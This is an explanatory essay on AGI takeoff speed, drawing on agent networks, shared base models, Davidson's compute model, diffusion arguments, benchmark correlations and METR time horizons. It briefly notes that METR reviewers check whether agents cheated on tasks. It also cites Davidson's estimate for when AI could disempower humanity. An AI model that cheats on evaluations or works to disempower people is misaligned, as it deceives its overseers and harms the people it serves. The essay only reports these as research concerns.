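To delegate a task, an agent must find another agent, explain the task and check the result. Agents delegate little while this takes a lot of work. Tomašev and colleagues think that if common standards removed nearly all of that work, use of agents could grow faster than anyone could build safeguards. They also see reasons for delay. Companies that adopted electricity and computers first spent years reorganising, and their measured productivity fell before it rose.

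Falling costs can have a sudden effect because of how networks connect. Suppose agents form working partnerships at random, with an average of c partners each. In a very large network, the share S of agents in the largest connected group then satisfies:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

| Average partners per agent | Share of agents in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Close to 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
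| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

If agents choose partners at random and average fewer than one each, the network consists of small separate groups. Raising the average modestly above one connects most of the agents. Real agents would not choose partners at random, and connected agents may not work well together. Still, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) also argues that large groups of agents depend more on how they are connected than on each member's ability.

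A patchwork of agents could also become general suddenly if a much better orchestrator began assigning the work. Without one, it might gain skills slowly. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice when general AI arrives, because tests of individual agents would detect nothing new. They recommend tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone.

### Evidence from agent networks

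Handing work between companies' agents is still awkward. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. PYMNTS, in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), describes many competing standards for agents that buy and sell, and doubts that any one will win. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival companies were working together on common protocols by November, so these handoffs may become easier.

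Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the largest test of spontaneous cooperation so far. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, though people disputed how many were acting without human help. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for collective intelligence on Moltbook after it had passed two million agents. They defined collective intelligence as a group producing a better result than its best member could alone.

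The researchers added their own agents to the network, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post very hard exam questions, tasks that required combining information from several agents, and tasks that required only simple cooperation, such as counting in turn. The network did far worse than a single leading model on the exam questions, and most of the other posts received no reply. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also found that Moltbook's agents barely changed in response to one another, despite their numbers.

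Moltbook gave its agents no reason to cooperate, so it is a weak test of a market that rewards cooperation. Li and colleagues found that when agents did reply, they often combined the information correctly. If low participation were the only obstacle, payment or a good orchestrator might remove it quickly.

Agents can also fail when they do participate. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes Silo-Bench, a benchmark that gives each agent only part of the information needed for a task. In more than 1,600 runs, leading agents communicated actively but often failed to turn their messages into a correct joint answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded. The paper suggests that agents may coordinate better when they share a task with real consequences, but this still needs testing.

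Anthropic's thousand agents succeeded together on Fermat's Last Theorem, but they had a lead agent and an automatic grader. A patchwork of existing services would need an orchestrator that could lead equally well on tasks with no such grader and keep track of the overall goal while other agents came and went. The fastest route to a patchwork AGI might therefore produce something close to a unified agent.

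## Does a shared base model make automation arrive all at once?

General AI could also arrive quickly without an orchestrator, because many AI services now share a few base models, and improving one model can improve thousands of services. In 2023, Matthew Barnett turned this into an argument about cost in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*.

Barnett understood Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, so automation would spread slowly through the economy. One reader objected that Drexler never said this, and cited a section on how broad knowledge can help a system do a narrow task safely. Barnett accepted that Drexler may not have intended it, but his own point was about the shared cost of training a base model.

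### One large cost and many small ones

Suppose developers want to automate n tasks. If each needs its own model at a cost of c, they pay:

n × c

If they can build one general model for F and adapt it to each task for m, they pay:

F + n × m

In Barnett's illustration, a separate model for each task costs $1 trillion, while a shared model costs $999 billion to build plus $1 billion for each task it automates. The first task therefore costs $1 trillion either way. The second costs another $1 trillion with a separate model but only $1 billion with the shared one. For 1,000 tasks, separate models cost $1,000 trillion and the shared model costs about $2 trillion, nearly half of it spent before any task is automated.

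If developers spend $500 billion a year on separate models, they automate one task every two years. With a shared model, they automate nothing for two years, then 500 tasks a year, and finish the list at the end of the fourth year. Barnett concluded that we would go very quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything, the kind of large lump Hanson had thought unlikely.

The shared model also changes which tasks are worth automating. If automating a task is worth $5 billion, nobody would spend $1 trillion on it, but adapting an existing model for $1 billion would leave a $4 billion profit. A developer would need about 250 such tasks to earn back the $999 billion spent on the base model. Few companies could take that risk, so Barnett expected a handful of firms to supply the base models for everyone. He thought a firm using a hundredth of the leader's training compute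 would have almost no customers.

A shared base model doesn't require a unified agent. Large general models cost more to run, so Barnett expected companies to shrink them as far as each task allowed. A translation service might use a small model, while an AI chief executive would need one with the broadest possible abilities. Drexler's picture doesn't require many competing developers either. One reader remembered him saying that he could easily imagine all the AI services being housed on one floor of DeepMind's building.

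### Paying for generality in instalments

The example assumes that the general model is useless until developers have spent the full $999 billion. Barnett knew this was too simple. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general again. Suppose developers instead build three models, each costing ten times as much as the last, and each general enough for more of the 1,000 tasks:

| Base model | Its cost | Tasks it can do once adapted | Cost of adapting it to the new tasks | Total spent so far |
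|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $9 billion | 50 | $50 billion | $59 billion |
| Second | $90 billion | 300 | $250 billion | $399 billion |
| Third | $900 billion | 1,000 | $700 billion | $1,999 billion |

The total is the same as before, but the first task is now automated after $10 billion of spending instead of $1 trillion. Income from the early tasks can help pay for the later models, and the public sees 300 tasks automated before the most expensive model exists. Automation is still partly sudden, because the last model makes it possible to automate another 700 tasks. If the first two models could do only 5 and 15 tasks, automation would be almost as sudden as in Barnett's original example. How suddenly automation arrives therefore depends on how much more general a model must be to do most tasks than to do the first few.

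Each model may combine many small improvements. A reader of Barnett's post quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2023 that the step up to GPT-4 came from hundreds of changes whose effects multiplied, though it looked like one change from outside.

Adaptation can also cost more for some tasks than for others. Suppose the general model is finished, and developers still have $500 billion a year to adapt it, starting with the cheapest tasks. The first 200 tasks, at $100 million each, take about two weeks. The next 600, at $1 billion each, take 14 months, and the last 200, at $10 billion each, take four years. Automating the whole list takes more than five years after the model is ready, compared with two when every task cost the same.

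Somebody also has to find all these tasks and build products for them. Another reader of Barnett's post asked who would do this for perhaps ten thousand uses of AI. To cover them all, an AI company would have to be enormous or use its own AI to do most of the work. If other businesses did it instead, each would adapt the model at its own pace.

### From computing power to years

Barnett guessed that automating almost everything people do would take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute than automating a few valuable tasks, or 100,000 to 10 billion times as much. If the true difference was 5 orders of magnitude, he expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, which depends on how quickly the world economy doubles.

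Better algorithms help to close this gap, because they let developers get the same result from less computing. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute. An algorithm that needs half as much computing counts as a doubling. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed to cross a gap of k orders of magnitude is:

years = k / log₁₀(g)

In the early 2020s, developers of leading language models increased their training compute roughly fourfold a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Together, these trends multiplied effective compute by about 12 a year. The other rows of the table use slower and faster rates.

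| Yearly growth in effective compute | 4 orders of magnitude | 5 orders | 10 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.4 years | 10.5 years | 21 years |
| 5 times | 5.7 years | 7.2 years | 14.3 years |
| 12 times | 3.7 years | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |

At 12 times a year, Barnett's range becomes about five to nine years. If the 1,000 tasks were spread evenly over the shorter end of that range, AI would become able to do about 18 more of them every month. Employers would find that very fast, but no single model would add the ability to do most of the tasks at once.

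Barnett distinguished two ways progress could be sudden. A small increase in computing could make AI much more general, which he did not expect. Or computing and algorithms could start to improve much faster, for instance because AI was doing AI research. The world would then move down the table faster, but no single step would be larger.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson had already modeled this gap in detail for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and explained the model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). He started from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast based on three quantities: how much computing it would take to train general AI with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount, and how much computing the largest training runs use. In that forecast, general AI becomes possible when the largest run uses as much computing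 as training general AI then requires.

Davidson made two main changes. In his model, investors spend more on chips and algorithms as AI becomes more valuable, so both improve faster. AI also automates part of the research before it can do everything, which he estimates shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He was measuring what AI can do, not how much companies use it.

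Davidson guessed that the end point needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point. This gap of four orders of magnitude is smaller than Barnett's, but Barnett started from an earlier point, when AI could do only a few valuable tasks. Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. His median takeoff of about three years implies average growth of roughly 20-fold a year.

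The table gives his probabilities, assuming that general AI arrives by 2100. The third column covers only tasks in AI research. The last column gives the probabilities if the median computing requirement for general AI, using 2020 algorithms, is about 10³¹ operations instead of his preferred 10³⁶.

| Length of takeoff | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All tasks, lower requirement |
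|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

Takeoff looks slower in the third column because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it is already speeding up its own development.

The 10,000-fold gap is the least certain part of the model. Davidson argued from biology that it could be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs only about ten times as much computing. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, even though AI is much better at some tasks than others. Davidson noted that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, without coming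 close to automating the rest. AI could likewise do 20% of today's tasks by methods that don't extend to the other 80%.

Davidson wrote this when he thought AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks, and he considered general AI unlikely before 2030. Fast progress since then has made the lower computing requirement, and therefore a shorter takeoff, more plausible. The measure has held up well. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that improvements since 2020 had come from more computing, and that researchers could express the gains from better algorithms as a multiple of computing.

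Davidson's model has no sudden jump, but it allows takeoff to last less than a year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compared such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which would be gradual and continuous but also fast and terrifying.

### The cost of putting AI to use

Barnett's m covers a small amount of extra training, but businesses also have to build a product, teach people to use it and reorganise their work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these later stages will spread AI's transformative effects over decades. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

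*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods from the development of products, and both from the time that people and institutions take to adapt. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from software. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps of their own, while extremely personalised software would come only after much wider adaptation.

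If the full cost of adopting AI were $50 billion per task instead of $1 billion, automating 1,000 tasks would cost about $51 trillion, and the shared model would account for only 2% of that. Making the model cheaper or finishing it sooner would then hardly change when the economy was automated. Money also can't easily shorten some delays, such as the years needed to change a law or see how patients respond to a treatment.

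In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about pesticides, which suggests that people still had to adapt a general model to farming.

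These examples are from 2025 or earlier, and one of them shows that a barrier can be removed quickly. Use of reasoning models rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically whether to reason at length. Users no longer had to choose from a menu, and they didn't need to reorganise anything. Barriers like those in air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks, are much harder to remove.

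Davidson also expected adoption to lag behind capability. If people can keep AI under control, he thought AI might take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but companies might take about ten years to go from using it in 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Workers whose jobs are at risk would resist, and many people would be reluctant to let AI make important decisions.

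But he gave two reasons why adoption could catch up abruptly. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research, then release them to everyone once they were far better than people. And highly capable AI might help companies get past the barriers, for instance by honestly persuading regulators that it was safe.

On his account of partial automation, the difficulty of reorganising also matters less. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so companies normally spend decades rearranging work so that a machine can do some of them. An AI that can do the whole job requires much less rearrangement because it can take over the existing role. If such an AI arrives only a few years after AI that can do a fifth of the job, many companies will never have reorganised for the weaker version, and they would go from little automation to nearly complete automation in one step. New companies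 can also avoid reorganising by designing their work around AI from the start, as Andon did with its shops.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the AI, so a better technical design can't remove them. They concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes a similar exception for a future discontinuity but maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

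In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give more room to fast progress in AI than in earlier versions of their view. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will do more to set the pace. They also think people can change the bottlenecks. If clinical trials limit how fast AI can deliver new drugs, they want researchers to ask whether some tests could run on computers and whether regulators could work differently. On this view, how hard AI is to adopt depends partly on political choices, so nobody can forecast it from the technology alone.

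Very capable AI could also be adopted slowly. Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. He estimated that $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is a good place to measure the difference between doing a task and delivering a product, because developers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately.

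The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete an assigned task on their own. With all three generations, activity changed as follows:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
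| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still review changes and prepare software for release. The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents. These agents can't release software directly, so the researchers did not calculate their effect on releases, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Without the agents, the rise in commits is 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

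Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at the later stages. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code would be useless without a matching amount of human work. The estimate of 0.25 is not far above that. A simplified version with one human stage, and equal weight on code and human work, gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

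Code, human work and output all start at 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. Once code is abundant, doubling the capacity of the human stage doubles output. AI that writes code could therefore have a modest effect for years, then a large one when AI can also review and release the code.

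Automating those stages might not be enough. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. New apps had been appearing more often since mid-2025, especially on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need an app store and may have benefited more.

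## Have AI abilities broadened together so far?

Developers with AI tools wrote far more code but released only a little more software, so AI did not help equally at every stage of development. A shared base model could still be improving every ability at once, with some abilities starting further behind. If so, a model that gets better at mathematics should also get better at law, office work and long programming jobs. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give some evidence on whether this happens.

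### One factor behind many scores

Early in the 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in this tradition describes correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities. Krakauer treated 39 AI models from 2019 to 2025 as the pupils and 14 benchmarks as the exams, and found strongly positive correlations between benchmarks.

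Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicted its rank in another subject almost as well as it predicted its rank on a second coding test.

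To extract a general factor, researchers look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If there are n benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component explains about half of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. With 39 unrelated benchmarks, the share would be under 3%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 51%. The benchmarks' weights on this component were all positive and fairly similar, ranging among the main benchmarks from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest mathematics.

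Epoch uses this pattern to justify a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI relates them with a logistic curve, which has this general form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 130, the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would score about 12%. A model with an ECI of 150, the value for GPT-5, would score 50%, and one with an ECI of 170 would score 88%. Because the index estimates difficulty as well as capability, it can compare models that did not take all the same tests, including models released years apart.

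However, the index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on a chart of ECI scores therefore can't show by itself that AI is improving at a steady rate.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast progress appears. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, on which its Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd contrasted this with outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch's scale, and guessed that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that the outside estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the estimates were not independent evidence against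 an acceleration.

### Why correlated scores don't prove a common cause

Suppose that training a model in coding does nothing for its mathematics, and vice versa. Two developers spend more on both subjects every year, but A favours coding and B favours mathematics. Their models might score as follows:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 30 | 20 |
| B, year 1 | 20 | 30 |
| A, year 2 | 60 | 50 |
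| B, year 2 | 50 | 60 |
| A, year 3 | 90 | 80 |
| B, year 3 | 80 | 90 |

Coding and math ability have a correlation of 0.92 across all six models, even though the model that is better at coding each year is worse at math. The correlation is entirely due to growing budgets. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Epoch describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers do the work needed for each because customers want them all.

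Epoch found a hint of the contingent world in the variation that the general factor did not explain. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks from those that were good at interpreting images and video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models' skill in that area did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and the models were released in 2024 and 2025.

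Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to pay for practice tasks in particular industries if general training were enough. But practice in one industry might also help in others, so the spending isn't conclusive. A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

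If planning, action and professional knowledge depend on a common underlying ability, one advance could quickly improve all three. If they don't, developers could still improve them all at the same time, but they would have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress would slow if investment slowed.

A general factor also can't show that every model lacks some ability, even an important one. If all models score zero on a benchmark, their scores don't vary, so the benchmark has no effect on the correlations.

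### How METR measures autonomy

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI can do on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve relating success to task length:

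success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a 10-hour horizon and b at 0.8, an agent would succeed on 78% of two-hour tasks and 25% of 40-hour tasks.

A horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep running. It is also an average over tasks on which an agent's success varies widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

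Time horizons have grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

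In November, METR published new results on much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If a working week is 40 hours, AI had reached the top of Cotra's likely range more than a month early.

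Today's models may be able to do more than that. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, agents work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, including some that are tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% in July.

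### How precise are the horizons?

The estimates are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks, and a test that a model nearly always passes can't measure the upper limit of the model's ability. The set also had only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on 5 of them and estimated the other times.

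As fewer test tasks remained hard for the newest models, small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. By June, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, even with 38 of its hardest software tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. If METR timed unusually fast or slow people throughout, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend itself.

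A steady doubling time also doesn't mean ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how task length relates to difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have needed little improvement in the models.

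The reverse could happen on longer tasks. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster and faster, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can build a large feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a project with a million lines of code. Longer jobs may need skills that shorter ones don't.

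### Similar trends at different levels

Most of METR's tasks involve computing. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

In July 2025 METR compared AI time horizons across several domains. They were growing roughly exponentially in each, but their lengths were very different. Horizons on tasks that involved using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, a horizon takes about two years to grow by that much. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling less than once a year. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks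 to differ by several orders of magnitude.

This suggests that many of AI's cognitive abilities have been rising together but are at very different levels. If so, AI would take over a company's software tasks years before its other office work, even if the same advances improved AI's ability to do both.

Records from AI companies show that agents' abilities vary widely even within computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company uses coding agents in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Results on METR's tasks suggest that agents succeed on about half of jobs lasting a week. In OpenAI's own work,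 they had about the same success rate on jobs less than a tenth as long.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam used ECI scores to estimate METR's horizon for each company's models. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam put the leading horizon in September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

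These figures may overstate the gap, because some real tasks are impossible as assigned. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is that far ahead, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

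### Breadth in paid work

Two tests from 2025 covered a much wider range of jobs and gave very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on about 48% of tasks. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

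*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including architectural plans, product animations and video games. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

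The two tests measured different kinds of work. GDPval supplied the files and clear instructions, and usually asked for a single document. The freelance projects often combined several kinds of file, and one serious fault could make the whole project unacceptable. They also depended far more on visual design, which the models of the time did less well than writing.

All these scores are nearly a year old or older, and models have improved a great deal since. In a newer test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores, so even the best general scores did not guarantee acceptable work at one small research organisation.

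### Breadth in cognition

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure breadth directly. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and took their list of abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each of these ten counts for 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
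- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% on this test, and GPT-5, released more than two years later, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories.

Adding up the scores treats abilities as if they could replace one another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth would score 90%, but if the missing ability were long-term memory, the system would retain nothing from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised this, and compared intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The lowest of the ten scores would measure general AI better than their sum, and by that measure GPT-5 was no more general than GPT-4.

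### What still lags

By late 2026, AI's clearest weakness is in work that nobody can grade automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes such tasks from METR's November results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

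METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The ratings are too coarse to show whether this improvement is as fast as in coding. Matt Putz, who worked on the evaluation, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

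The way developers train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check a proof or run code thousands of times a day. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because the results may take months and people may still disagree about them. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved software tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

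Learning on the job is harder to assess because most tests leave it out. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained, so they can't measure what an employee learns from a year with the same colleagues and customers. Saved notes can partly replace this learning, but only if the agent searches them at the right moment, which Luna did not always do.

AI also still depends on people for much physical work, as in Andon's shops. This matters a great deal for the economy, but it isn't evidence against general AI, which covers only cognitive tasks.

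### Why forecasts differ by two decades

On 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. This is his term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel about a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

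An AI could pass Legg's test without passing the panel's. A typical person can follow instructions, learn a new office routine and notice an obvious mistake, but can't do the work of a surgeon's legal adviser or a structural engineer, let alone do it better than nine in ten professionals. The panel's milestone also requires AI to surpass strong professionals in every occupation. If AI did so in 199 of 200 occupations in 2030 and in the last one in 2050, it would reach the milestone in 2050.

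METR's figures give a rough idea of how much difference this could make. If Minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, and AI's time horizon in the slowest occupation is then a thousandth of what it needs to be, closing that gap would take about ten doublings.

| Doubling time in the slowest occupation | Time to close the gap | Date of the panel's milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 2031 |
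| 12 months | 10 years | 2037 |
| 20 months | 16.6 years | 2044 |

The first row is close to the recent pace in software, and the last is close to the pace METR found for self-driving in 2025. If the slowest occupations improve at the last rate, definitions explain most of the gap between Legg's date and the panel's. If every occupation improves as fast as software, definitions explain only a few years of the gap, and the rest comes from disagreement about the pace of progress. The panel also answered before the models of summer and autumn 2026 were released, so some members may now expect earlier dates.

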